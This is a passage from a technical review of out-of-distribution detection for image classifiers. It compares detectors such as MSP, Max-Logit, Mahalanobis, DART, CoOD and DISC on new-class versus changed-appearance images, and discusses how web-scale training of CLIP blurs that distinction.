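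### Why Max-Logit wins one test and loses the other

In new-class detection on ImageNet-OOD, Max-Logit beats MSP by 0.7 points. In failure detection on the same images, MSP scores 86.9% and Max-Logit 84.1%. The detector should reject the new-class images in both tests, so Yang and colleagues looked for the cause among the known ones. They split these into images the classifier got right and images it got wrong, and computed how often each detector puts a pair of images in the stated order:

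| Higher score | Lower score | MSP | Max-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| known class, classified correctly | new class | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| known class, misclassified | new class | 54.7% | 61.8% |
| known class, classified correctly | known class, misclassified | 86.4% | 77.7% |

Max-Logit is no better than MSP at distinguishing images of new classes from correctly classified images. It outperforms MSP only in the second row, because it gives higher scores to known-class images that the classifier gets wrong.

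The AUROC for new-class detection is a weighted average of the first two rows. If *a* is the classifier's accuracy, then

AUROC = a × (first row) + (1 − a) × (second row)

For a ResNet-50, *a* is about 0.762, which gives 79.2% for MSP and 80.5% for Max-Logit. Compared with MSP, Max-Logit gains 1.7 points from the misclassified images and loses 0.5 on the correctly classified ones.

In failure detection, the detector should accept only correctly classified images, so the AUROC is a weighted average of the first and third rows. The images to reject are 31,807 from ImageNet-OOD and roughly 11,900 from ImageNet that the ResNet-50 misclassifies, so the weights are about 73% and 27%. The resulting AUROC is 86.8% for MSP and 84.0% for Max-Logit. The misclassified images account for 2.4 points of this 2.8-point difference. Max-Logit scores lower here because of the same tendency that gave it the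 lead in new-class detection.

Yang and colleagues call this behaviour the opposite of ideal for catching failures, and they are right. It still has some use when the aim is to collect new classes. In the insect system, an expert reviewing rejected photographs would see slightly fewer familiar insects that the classifier had mislabelled. But Max-Logit wouldn't find more new species for the same number of correctly classified photographs rejected.

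MSP was also the best of the nine at failure detection in the other four comparisons. For example, with renditions and ImageNet-OOD together, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 76.1%, compared with 68.9% for Max-Logit and 67.1% for ViM.

### The same behaviour as a success

Wang and colleagues also test the two shifts separately, but they want a detector to flag both. They treat an image as a collection of attributes. Some attributes, such as the shape of a bird's beak, help determine the class, while others can vary without changing it. A label-space shift changes the distribution of the attributes that help determine the class, and an input-space shift changes the distribution of the rest. This attribute-based definition describes real test sets much better than their formula with a fixed p(x).

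Separate test sets measure the two shifts. For ImageNet, the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) contains new classes, while ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R change the appearance of known ones. The SSB also has sets of unfamiliar birds, cars and aircraft, and Waterbirds shows known birds against backgrounds from Places. The table gives the AUROC for separating each ImageNet set from ordinary ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50. ODIN is an older detector that slightly alters the image and rescales the logits before computing the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

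| Detector | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | SSB-Easy | SSB-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64.6% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 75.0% |
| Max-Logit | 67.9% | 86.7% | 80.3% | 75.1% |
| Energy | 68.1% | 87.0% | 79.8% | 75.0% |
| ODIN | 63.7% | 85.6% | 74.6% | 75.3% |

Max-Logit beats MSP by 6.2 points on ImageNet-R but by no more than about 0.1 on either half of the SSB. This agrees with the results on ImageNet-OOD, where the newer scores also reacted more strongly to renditions and barely improved on new classes. The SSB is badly contaminated with known classes, so its agreement with a cleaner set makes both results more credible.

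The two teams draw opposite conclusions. Wang and colleagues recommend Max-Logit and energy as the most reliable detectors, partly because of their high scores on ImageNet-R. Yang and colleagues count the same low scores for renditions as a fault:

| Detector | Wang and colleagues: flag ImageNet-R, accept ImageNet | Yang and colleagues: accept ImageNet-R, reject ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.5% | 48.0% |
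| Max-Logit | 86.7% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.0% | 38.9% |

The detector that is best in one column is worst in the other.

Wang and colleagues want detectors to flag changed appearance as well as new classes, for a practical reason. They describe a car trained to recognise other vehicles in daylight. It needs to detect a bicycle, which it has no label for, but also nightfall, because its accuracy will probably drop. They agree that a classifier would ideally cope with the dark, and want detection for when it can't. The disagreement continues in newer work. *COOkeD* treats input-shifted images as ones to accept, whereas Karmacharya and colleagues still count flagging them as a success.

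An AUROC of 87% on ImageNet-R is still higher than the drop in accuracy can explain. A ResNet-50 is right on about 76% of ImageNet and 36% of ImageNet-R. A detector that gave 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one would separate the two sets with an AUROC of 70%, which is 50% plus half of the 40-point difference in accuracy. Anything above 70% must come from scoring renditions lower than photographs even when the classifier is right on both or wrong on both. MSP also exceeds 70%, but by less.

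### Training on examples of unfamiliar images

Outlier Exposure also trains a classifier on auxiliary images that belong to none of its classes. The classifier is trained to spread its probability evenly over the classes for these images. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that training with 300,000 random images raised MSP's average AUROC over six test sets from 93.4% to 98.6%.

On ImageNet, the results were much worse. Wang and colleagues tried two sources of auxiliary images, Places and YFCC15M (about 15 million photographs from Flickr), with Max-Logit as the detector:

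| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | SSB-Easy | SSB-Hard | Unfamiliar birds, easy set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 86.7% | 80.3% | 75.1% | 88.3% |
| Outlier Exposure with Places | 61.8% | 80.5% | 82.4% | 75.6% | 79.2% |
| Outlier Exposure with YFCC15M | 64.1% | 82.0% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 75.2% |

Whether part of this result counts as a failure depends on the convention. With Places, the classifier flags fewer renditions and corrupted photographs, and finds slightly more of the new ImageNet classes. By the standards of the ImageNet-OOD paper, these changes are all improvements. The result on birds is bad under either convention, and results on the car and aircraft sets also got worse.

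Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to how closely the auxiliary images resemble the test images. They searched the training and auxiliary images together for a test image's nearest neighbours. On the small benchmarks, the nearest neighbours were auxiliary images. On the large benchmarks, this happened much less consistently, and detection got worse as the distance between auxiliary and test images grew. The method may therefore teach a network to recognise particular kinds of outlier, with little benefit for others.

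Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested whether detectors fitted on examples of new classes still work when the test images come from a different dataset. They fitted small detectors to the features of 11 unchanged ImageNet classifiers. In one version, the examples came from the same dataset as the test images, though no image appeared in both. In the other, they came only from different datasets. A simple linear detector scored 98.9% in the first version and 91.7% in the second, while a detector that used no such examples scored 89.1%. Fitting therefore seemed to add roughly 10 points, but only about 2.5 when the examples came from other datasets. On CIFAR-100, fitting on other datasets scored lower than not fitting at all (74.7% against 80.8%).

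These detectors seem to have learned more than each dataset's style. Lee and Kang found that the drop was several times larger when a detector's inputs showed which known classes an image resembled. A detector fitted on plants might learn to label anything close to certain known classes as new, a rule that depends more on the pictures' subject than on their appearance. Tuning a single setting on OpenOOD's validation images caused no such drop, so the usual way of choosing a detector's settings seems safe, at least when there is only one to choose.

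### Outlier-aware accuracy

Wang and colleagues recognise that rewarding a detector for flagging every rendition conflicts with wanting classifiers to recognise them. Their Outlier-Aware Accuracy (OAA) is an attempt to measure both at once. At a threshold τ,

OAA(τ) = (accepted images with the right class + rejected shifted images with the wrong class) / all images

A correctly classified rendition counts toward the score only if the detector accepts it, and a misclassified one only if the detector rejects it. The mean OAA averages this score over many thresholds.

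The measure resembles one minus the detection error rate, but treats misclassified ordinary photographs differently. With a threshold of 0.68 on the six images used to compare the scoring rules, the detector accepts the two correctly classified images and rejects the other four, so its detection error rate is zero. Its OAA is 5/6, or 83%, because one of the rejected images is a misclassified ordinary photograph. Accepting that photograph wouldn't raise the score, because its predicted class is wrong. A score of 1, which Wang and colleagues describe as perfect detection and recognition, is therefore possible only if the classifier makes no mistakes on ordinary photographs.

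MSP has the highest mean OAA at 0.661, followed by Max-Logit at 0.658 and energy at 0.655. Max-Logit led on ImageNet-R when detectors got credit for rejecting correctly classified renditions, but it loses that lead under OAA, which gives no such credit. This is only weak support for MSP because the differences are tiny and the average includes thresholds that nobody would use, although the result comes from a paper that otherwise recommends Max-Logit.

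### Do transformers behave the same way?

All 13 networks in the ImageNet-OOD comparison are convolutional. The evidence on transformers is more scattered, and most of it covers only part of the comparison.

Wang and colleagues include a small vision transformer trained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images. On this model, Max-Logit beat MSP by 6.8 points on ImageNet-R and by about 1 point on each half of the SSB, similar to its leads on the ResNet-50. However, the table appears to contain copying errors. Its rows for an ordinary DenseNet-121 repeat the ResNet-50's figures, and the transformer's MSP scores on the SSB match those of another detector on the ResNet-50 to two decimal places.

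*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared detectors on convolutional networks and transformers, using four sets of small images. Simple scores based on class probabilities were best at finding misclassified images on both types of network. This extends one of the main results on ImageNet-OOD to transformers, though on easier data. The best detectors for unfamiliar datasets depended on the network. On fine-tuned transformers, most of these measured how well an image's features can be reconstructed from the main directions of the training features. The study grouped its test sets by their overall distance from the training data, so its results can't show whether these detectors respond to class or to appearance.

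Driving scenes give more direct evidence. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used features from a ResNet-50 and a Swin-B transformer, both trained on ImageNet, to detect fog, rain and unexpected objects on the road. On weather, both networks were competitive with foundation models that had the same design but broader training. On objects, they fell behind those models, with an especially large gap for Swin-B. However, the two tasks aren't equally hard, because fog changes the whole image, while an object on the road may fill only a small part of it.

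The most impressive result on ImageNet-OOD comes from Rozumnyi and colleagues. Their best detector on the transformer EVA02-L, NECO, reached an AUROC of 96.2%, compared with 80.7% for the best detector on the 13 convolutional networks. NECO measures how much of an image's feature vector lies along the main directions of the training features. But EVA02-L was trained on ImageNet-21k before ImageNet-1k, and ImageNet-OOD's images come from ImageNet-21k, so the model may well have been trained on these "new" classes with their correct labels. With EVA02-L, NECO does almost as well on NINCO, which takes only one of its 64 classes from ImageNet-21k, so earlier training on the same images is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Rozumnyi and colleagues did not test the detector on ImageNet-R, so their result doesn't show whether it would also reject a drawing of an ostrich.

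## Why do detectors confuse the two shifts, and can they be made to tell them apart?

On ImageNet-OOD, detectors tended to rate a drawing of a known class as less familiar than a photograph of a new class. This happens because training rewards a classifier only for telling its known classes apart. If the classes are aeroplanes, cats and trucks, fur is enough to identify a cat, so the network does not need to learn how cats differ from dogs.

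Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on these three CIFAR-10 classes. The model was 95% accurate on them, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped its features for cats. The Mahalanobis detector identified the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

Detectors can make the opposite mistake just as easily. A sketch of a cat may lack the fur that the network relies on, so its features can lie far from those of the training photographs even though cats are one of the training classes.

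### How blur and sketching move the scores

Most detectors start from one of two things: the features e(x), which the network computes just before its last layer, or the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x), which the last layer computes from the features. The energy score uses the logits:

energy(x) = log(exp f₁(x) + … + exp f_K(x))

Many papers put a minus sign in front, so a higher value means a less familiar image. Without it, the detector accepts images with high scores, as with MSP.

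Suppose that blur weakens the features and so halves every logit. With three classes and invented logits, the scores are:

| Image | Logits | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| sharp photograph of a triceratops | 5, 2, 1 | 93.6% | 5.07 |
| the same photograph, blurred | 2.5, 1, 0.5 | 73.6% | 2.81 |
| sharp photograph of a *T. rex* | 4.5, 1, 1 | 94.3% | 4.56 |

Halving the logits doesn't change their order, so the classifier still labels the blurred photograph "triceratops". But both of its scores are now lower than the *T. rex*'s, so any threshold that rejects the *T. rex* also rejects the blurred triceratops.

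The Mahalanobis score uses the features:

score(x) = −min over *c* of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Here μ_c is the average of the training features for class *c*, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each squared difference by that feature's variance and adds up the results. A difference therefore counts for less if the feature varies a lot in the training data.

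For example, suppose a network has two features, one for body shape (variance 4) and one for surface texture (variance 1). The average triceratops is at (10, 5). A *T. rex* at (6, 5) differs from that average by 4 in shape, so its score is −16/4, or −4. A sketch of a triceratops at (9, 1) differs by 1 in shape and 4 in texture, so its score is −(1/4 + 16/1), or −16.25. A detector with a threshold between these scores would reject the sketch and accept the *T. rex*.

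An output score measures how strongly or clearly an image matches the known classes, and a feature score measures its distance from the training images. Either score can change when the class stays the same, and a new class does not necessarily change either score.

In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at the highest severity, to both the known-class ImageNet photographs and five sets of new classes. MSP's average AUROC fell from 86.9% to 72.8% and the energy score's from 85.5% to 76.2%. The Mahalanobis detector's fell from 80.6% to 26.3%, which means that corrupted photographs of known classes usually lay farther from the training features than corrupted images of new classes did. This reversal did not occur on CIFAR-100 with a different network, where the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell only from 70.0% to 59.2%.

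### Doubt about the label is not novelty

Li and colleagues give evidence that a classifier can be uncertain about images of known classes and confident about images of new ones. Many ImageNet photographs show things from several known classes, so a good classifier should be uncertain which label to choose. Output scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified clear pictures of dogs as trucks with high confidence.

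They also report that output scores did no better than chance on the "striped" category of Textures. This is weaker evidence, because the stripes often belong to zebras, a known class.

### How much could a better detector recover?

Li and colleagues then tried to measure how much of the error comes from missing information. For four networks trained on ImageNet-1k (two ResNets and two vision transformers), they fitted a linear classifier to features from both known and new classes and tested it on held-out images. They call this classifier an oracle because it is trained on labelled examples of the new classes, which an ordinary detector never sees. They attribute the oracle's errors to indistinguishable features.

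The second part of the error comes from irrelevant features. The Mahalanobis formula uses every direction in which the features vary, but only some of these separate the new classes from the known ones. Li and colleagues pooled the features from known and new classes, found the main directions of variation, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best result.

Suppose the Mahalanobis detector has an AUROC of 75%, which rises to 87% with the selected directions, and the oracle reaches 90%. Then 10 of the detector's 25 points of error come from indistinguishable features, 12 from irrelevant ones and 3 from something else. In the real experiments, selecting directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

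Nobody can make this selection in advance, because the right directions depend on the new classes. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions that worked best on ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist. ViM and relative Mahalanobis, a variant of the Mahalanobis detector, are designed to pick out useful directions from the known classes alone. On the transformers, they did little better than the plain Mahalanobis detector and sometimes did worse.

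Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible, which is too strong. The oracle is linear and uses only the last layer of features, so a curved boundary or an earlier layer might separate more of the images. It also has an unfair advantage because it trains on examples from the dataset it is tested on. Lee and Kang found that most of the benefit of such examples disappears when they come from other datasets. An oracle for iNaturalist may partly be recognising the look of iNaturalist photographs. The ImageNet-OOD result is the most informative of the three because the style of the pictures is controlled. The oracle also does worst there, with an error of over 5 points even for DINOv2, a very large network trained on web images.

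### Is there really no simple fix?

Several popular remedies failed in the same paper. Adding the MSP and Mahalanobis scores together helped on Textures but didn't clearly help on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate uncertainty about a network's parameters, which shrinks as the training set grows, even though more training data doesn't make new classes any less likely to appear. When Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian last layer on more images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, it got worse at detecting new classes.

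They also tried adding an explicit "other" class. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in "other", but it did not put hamsters or mice there, because they are more like porcupines than cups.

Estimating p(x) directly with a model of the images does not avoid the problem. Li and colleagues point out that the probability of an image being new depends on p(x | new)/p(x), and p(x) is only the denominator. In their example, known values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and new values from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the known values gives the highest score to 0 and lower scores on either side, for an AUROC of 85.5%. A score that decreases as the value increases gets 92.1%, although it describes the known values very poorly. It does better because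 whoever chose it knew that the new values would be larger.

This example also shows that the claim of "no simple fix" is convincing for a detector that has only images of known classes and must cope with any new class, but less convincing for every practical use. A network that must separate 1,000 classes has to learn many more features than one that separates three, and SCALE detected the iNaturalist plants with an AUROC of 98% on an ordinary ResNet-50. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* accepts much of the diagnosis, citing Li and colleagues on the blind spots of learned features, but proposes to get around them with additional measurements. A dependable fix has to add information that the classifier's training did not provide.

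### Red ink and black ink

Anthony and colleagues found a case where unhelpful directions hide an obvious input shift. They trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign using photographs without marks, then tested detectors on photographs with ink on the skin. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink, which does not.

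This is surprising because an object that looks less like the training images should be easier to detect. Anthony and colleagues call it the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

Red and black marks might differ in more than colour, so the team also recoloured the colour charts that doctors place beside lesions. They turned reddish charts black and gave green, blue, black and grey charts the average colour of a lesion. Detectors again did better on the lesion-coloured versions.

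A second experiment, on chest X-rays, changed the feature the networks were trained to recognize, an enlarged heart, which normally appears as a bright region. The team added small squares covering 1% of the image and found bright squares easier to detect than dark ones, by about 6 points of AUROC. When they darkened the hearts and retrained the networks, dark squares became the easier ones to detect, by about 4 points.

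Across 40 detectors, those that use features from inside the network lost an average of 7.1 points on colours unlike the lesion, while those that use its outputs or last features lost 1.5. The second group isn't better overall, though. None of its 13 detectors exceeded 77% on the original colour charts, and 11 of the 17 in the first group exceeded 85% on the lesion-coloured ones.

The likely explanation is the Σ⁻¹ in the Mahalanobis formula, which gives less weight to differences along directions in which the training features already vary a lot. Colour differences between marks tended to lie along such directions (a rank correlation of 0.47). In the two-feature example, a difference of 4 in shape counted a quarter as much as the same difference in texture. Removing the five directions that best separated lesion-coloured charts from the others narrowed the gap between red and other ink, but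 this requires examples of marks in different colours. Randomly changing the colours of the training images needs no such examples, but its effects were inconsistent, and strong changes reduced accuracy by 5.5 points.

The effect also appeared on new classes in a test on pills and metal nuts, where the known classes were types of defect and the new class was an ink mark. On the nuts, KNN's AUROC was 71.0% for ink of a similar colour and 36.9% for other ink. The test included only 16 inked nuts and 18 inked pills, so it adds little to the results on skin.

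### Two averages from the test stream

One source of extra information is the place where the classifier will work. SCONE, which Bai and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains on unlabelled images that mix ordinary, input-shifted and new-class examples. DART, the method that Lee and colleagues introduce, also uses unlabelled mixed images but leaves the classifier unchanged. It processes test images in batches:

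1. In the first batch, it computes the MSP of every image and divides the images into two groups, one presumably known and the other new.
2. It averages the features of each group. The two averages are its prototypes.
3. In the next batch, it scores each image as d_new / (d_known + d_new), where the *d*s are distances to the two prototypes. An image at distance 3 from the known prototype and 6 from the new one gets 6/9, or 0.67.
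4. It divides the batch into two groups by this score and moves the prototypes towards the new averages. Then it repeats steps 3 and 4.

If a road becomes foggy, both prototypes soon come from foggy images, so the fog's effect mostly cancels out and the remaining difference between them reflects class. DART makes this comparison at several layers and averages the scores, because different corruptions damage different layers. It also checks every few batches whether the prototypes have swapped places.

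The table compares DART's AUROC with that of the best other detector in each test. In the corrupted tests, Lee and colleagues corrupted images from both known and new classes.

| Test | DART | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no corruption | 96.1% | 91.0% (relative Mahalanobis) |
| ImageNet, one corruption at a time | 89.1% | 80.0% (ODIN) |
| ImageNet, clean and noisy images mixed | 93.9% | 83.5% (GradNorm) |
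| ImageNet, all 15 corruptions mixed | 92.7% | 92.2% (ODIN) |
| CIFAR-100, no corruption | 89.8% | 91.9% (OODD) |
| CIFAR-100, one corruption at a time | 77.7% | 83.6% (OODD) |

OODD also adapts to the test stream, but it stores examples of new-class features and keeps its representation of the known classes fixed. On CIFAR-100, DART had a slightly lower FPR95 than OODD, but OODD did better on the other measure.

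DART's large gains on ImageNet depend on a favorable test stream, in which half of the images in each batch came from new classes, usually from a single dataset. When Lee and colleagues mixed all five new-class datasets, DART's AUROC was 68.1%. On corrupted ImageNet-O it was 66.6%, less than a point above OODD. They report that DART can work when only 1% of images come from new classes, if it starts with good prototypes.

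Some of DART's averages may also hide complete failures. On corrupted Places images, it had an excellent average FPR95 of 8.7% but an average AUROC of only 93.0%. Near-perfect results on 14 corruptions and reversed prototypes on the fifteenth would produce roughly these numbers, though other patterns could too.

These tests do not cover a further risk. DART always divides a batch into two groups, even if the batch contains no new classes. In a stream of photographs and cartoons of known animals, it could separate the photographs from the cartoons and then reject one group.

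### Checking an object's parts

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start instead from what is known about the classes. A language model lists the visible parts of each one, and CLIP helps to locate them in the picture. The detector, CoOD, then adds two scores:

- The first measures how well each part matches its description. It should notice that the body of a bucket has a different texture from the body of a basket.
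- The second compares the arrangement of the parts with that in a small collection of training images. It should notice a handle in the wrong place.

CoOD works without retraining but needs CLIP, the list of parts and about 1% of the training images. The table compares its AUROC with that of MCM, which applies MSP to CLIP's scores for how well an image matches each class name.

| New classes | MCM | CoOD |
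|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures | 90.2% | 96.2% |
| unfamiliar bird species | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet classes with similar parts, arranged differently | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| generated objects with a part in an impossible place | 54.5% | 94.2% |

The result on birds is the most impressive, because the new species share nearly all their parts with the known ones. The result on impossible objects could be partly due to the diffusion model that generated them. The gain was only 6.6 points on real photographs of classes with similar parts.

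Liu and colleagues used ObjectNet for input-shifted images. It shows familiar objects from odd angles and against cluttered backgrounds, and the detector should accept these images. They describe CoOD as "competitive" on this test, a weaker claim than they make for new classes. A change of viewpoint alters the arrangement of parts, so the second score is more likely than the first to make a familiar object look new. The relative weight of the two scores also needs tuning, either on validation images or on rotated and blurred training images that stand in for new classes. Tuning on blurred images could favour a detector that rejects blur, although CoOD's results changed little with the weight.

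The full version processes 1.5 images a second, compared with 89 for MCM. A simplified version that skips locating the parts processes 85 images a second and keeps most of the gain on ImageNet, with an AUROC of 95.4%.

### Can a detector name the shift?

A system that could recognise the type of shift could send a photograph of an unknown insect to an expert and ask for a blurred photograph to be retaken. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that a single score can't identify the type of shift. If a blurred image of a triceratops and a sharp image of a *T. rex* both score 0.6, the score can't distinguish them. The paper proves more generally that whenever different images share scores, different distributions of images can have exactly the same distribution of scores.

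The proof shows that such distributions exist, but it doesn't show that ImageNet-C and ImageNet-O are an example. The same reasoning applies to several scores used together if different images can have identical values for all of them. More measurements can still reduce the overlap in practice, which is the idea behind the paper's method, DISC.

DISC uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images of the known classes. It adds different amounts of noise to a test image, denoises each version with the model, and compares the images before and after denoising. The comparisons cover individual pixels, local structure, texture, frequencies and the features of other networks. Different shifts should produce different patterns across the noise levels.

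The experiments used five test sets for each training set. For ImageNet, they were ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-O, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A small network had to identify the set that an image came from:

| Information given to the small network | CIFAR-10 as known classes | ImageNet as known classes |
|---|---|---|
| best single score from a classifier | 52.9% | 23.5% |
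| all the ordinary detector scores together | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| DISC | 71.3% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10, combining ordinary scores works as well as DISC, but on ImageNet DISC works far better. Pixel differences alone give only 39.1% on ImageNet, so the other comparisons contribute a lot.

But the small network learned to identify datasets, and it needed labelled examples of each one. It could tell MNIST from ImageNet-C by the black background, without a general idea of what makes a class new. A fairer test would train the network on some label-shifted and input-shifted sets, then have it sort images from other sets by type of shift. DISC is also slow, because it runs the diffusion model at many noise levels.

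Used as an ordinary detector, DISC had an average AUROC of 74.0% on ImageNet, compared with 65.3% for the best classifier-based method. Part of the gain comes from rejecting images from ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, which this score counts as correct but full-spectrum evaluation counts as an error.

### What a gain on one family costs the other

Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on auxiliary images, has the clearest drawback. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it. With it, the network detected most sets of new classes better, though not MNIST, which looks very different from the auxiliary photographs. But its accuracy on input-shifted images fell by more than 10% across the sets they tried, which included the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images fell too. Training for low confidence on a wide range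 of images evidently also lowers confidence on unfamiliar images of known classes.

DART and CoOD can't lower a classifier's accuracy in this way because they don't change its weights. They could still reject more of its correct answers on input-shifted images. DART's tests on mixed clean and noisy images suggest that it avoids this problem when the shift is noise, but DART has no comparable test on renditions.

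Training a classifier to cope with input shifts also makes those shifts harder to detect from its outputs. Li and colleagues point out that designers build networks to give the same answer when an object moves within the picture, and add distorted training images so that distortion doesn't change the answer either. The better this works, the less the outputs change when an image's appearance changes. A system that must detect a failing camera should therefore measure the images themselves rather than rely on a robust classifier's uncertainty.

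## Does the division still hold for models trained on web-scale data?

An ImageNet-1k classifier has a fixed list of classes, and nearly all of its training images are ordinary photographs, so it is fairly easy to tell which classes and styles are new to it. Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from hundreds of millions of captioned web images instead. Their training has no list of classes, and the images include drawings, cartoons and blurry snapshots as well as clear photographs.

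### The user writes the list

CLIP turns images and captions into comparable lists of numbers, using an image network and a text network. As *COOkeD* explains, classifying an image takes four steps:

1. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a cat".
2. The text network turns each prompt into a list of numbers.
3. The image network does the same for the image, and the program computes the cosine similarity between the image and each prompt.
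4. The program multiplies the similarities by a constant, 100 in these models, and applies softmax.

Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes.

Suppose a user gives CLIP the photograph of the *T. rex* model and prompts for triceratops, ostrich and violin. With invented similarities of 0.27, 0.20 and 0.15, the logits are 27, 20 and 15, and "triceratops" gets a probability of 99.9%. The user then adds a fourth prompt, "a photo of a *Tyrannosaurus rex*", with a similarity of 0.33, and "*Tyrannosaurus rex*" gets 99.8%. Adding the prompt changes the image from label-shifted to an ordinary image of a known class, although the photograph and the network are the same.

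The formal definition of label-space shift gives the wrong result for CLIP. It requires p(y) = 0 in the training data for every class in the test data, and CLIP's training data almost certainly includes captioned pictures of *T. rex*. By that definition *T. rex* is not new, yet if CLIP has only three prompts and none of them names *T. rex*, every label it can assign is wrong. For a vision-language model, the known classes therefore have to be the classes in the prompts, and a new class is one that the prompts leave out, whether or not it appeared in the training data.

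The standard test sets of new classes can then become test sets of known classes. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduces a newer vision-language model, uses iNaturalist as an ordinary classification test with 2,101 classes. The original dataset has exactly that many plant classes, so the test probably includes the 110 that ImageNet detectors should reject. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 81.1% accuracy on SUN and 87.2% on Textures with a linear classifier trained on the features of a large vision model.

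*COOkeD* splits Textures in two, with 23 of its texture words as known classes and held-out words as new ones. Zero-shot CLIP separates the two groups with an AUROC of only 59.6%, but when the prompts are ImageNet's class names, Textures is one of the easier sets to reject.

The number of class names used as prompts matters too. On OpenOOD's near sets, the MCM detector has an AUROC of 68.9% with all 1,000 ImageNet names and 84.6% with 200 of them. The images to reject are the same in both tests, but in the second the images to accept come only from the 200 classes, so the shorter list may not explain the whole gain.

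### Drawings in the training data

Web images also make it less clear what counts as input-space shift. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) measured how many renditions LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, contains. They removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million images, and labelled 19,000 by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They counted an image as natural if it kept its fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified.

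They used these labels to build classifiers for the whole collection, with thresholds strict enough to give 98% precision on a validation set. By this count, at least 7.9% of the collection consists of renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The collection's renditions number about 16 million, more than 500 times as many images as ImageNet-R contains. With ordinary thresholds, the estimates are 13.9% for the collection and 1.2% for ImageNet's training set.

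To find out how much CLIP relies on these images, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets of natural images and seven of renditions, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
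| random sample of the collection | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |

Leaving out the renditions nearly halved accuracy on renditions but hardly affected accuracy on natural images, so the natural images were not simply worse training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cleaned the test sets, because some contained the wrong kind of image. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images they checked by hand, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. The gap was wider on the cleaned sets, where the model trained only on natural images scored 17.8% and the one trained on the random sample scored 39.6%.

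An earlier study by some of the same researchers seemed to show the opposite, because CLIP still did well after they removed the training images that most resembled the test sets. CLIP did well because at least 6.4% of the images they kept were renditions, according to the new count. Removing near-copies of the test images makes little difference if millions of other renditions remain.

The accuracy ratio between the two kinds of training stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger training sets. This is plausible but untested at the scale of the public CLIP models, which learned from many more images. The researchers also found that a model trained on more natural images needs fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what it learns from photographs carries over.

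They conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". The accuracy is real, so someone who needs to recognise cartoons can use CLIP. But a high score on ImageNet-R is poor evidence that the same model would handle a style that is rare on the web.

### New distortions for web-trained models

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about ImageNet-C in *LAION-C*. They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and compressed pictures. The Fréchet Inception Distance from LAION, computed with CLIP's features, is about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own test set, LAION-C. They did not train a model on web images without blur or noise, so the evidence is weaker than for renditions.

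LAION-C has six distortions that should be rare even on the web, each at five levels:

- **Mosaic:** small pictures of similar colour replace the tiles of the image.
- **Glitched:** parts of the image and its colour channels move sideways.
- **Vertical lines:** short coloured strokes replace the image's surfaces.
- **Luminance checkerboard:** squares become alternately lighter and darker.
- **Geometric shapes:** hundreds of circles, stars and squares cover the object.
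- **Stickers:** small patches from other photographs cover it.

The images come from 285 ImageNet classes, grouped into 16 broad ones such as bird, boat and tool. Each group has 273 photographs, which were distorted in various ways to make about 131,000 images. The small number of groups made it possible to test people. Nineteen students each classified 600 images, seeing each one for 2.5 seconds and then choosing an icon. The table gives some of the accuracies. Guessing would score about 6%.

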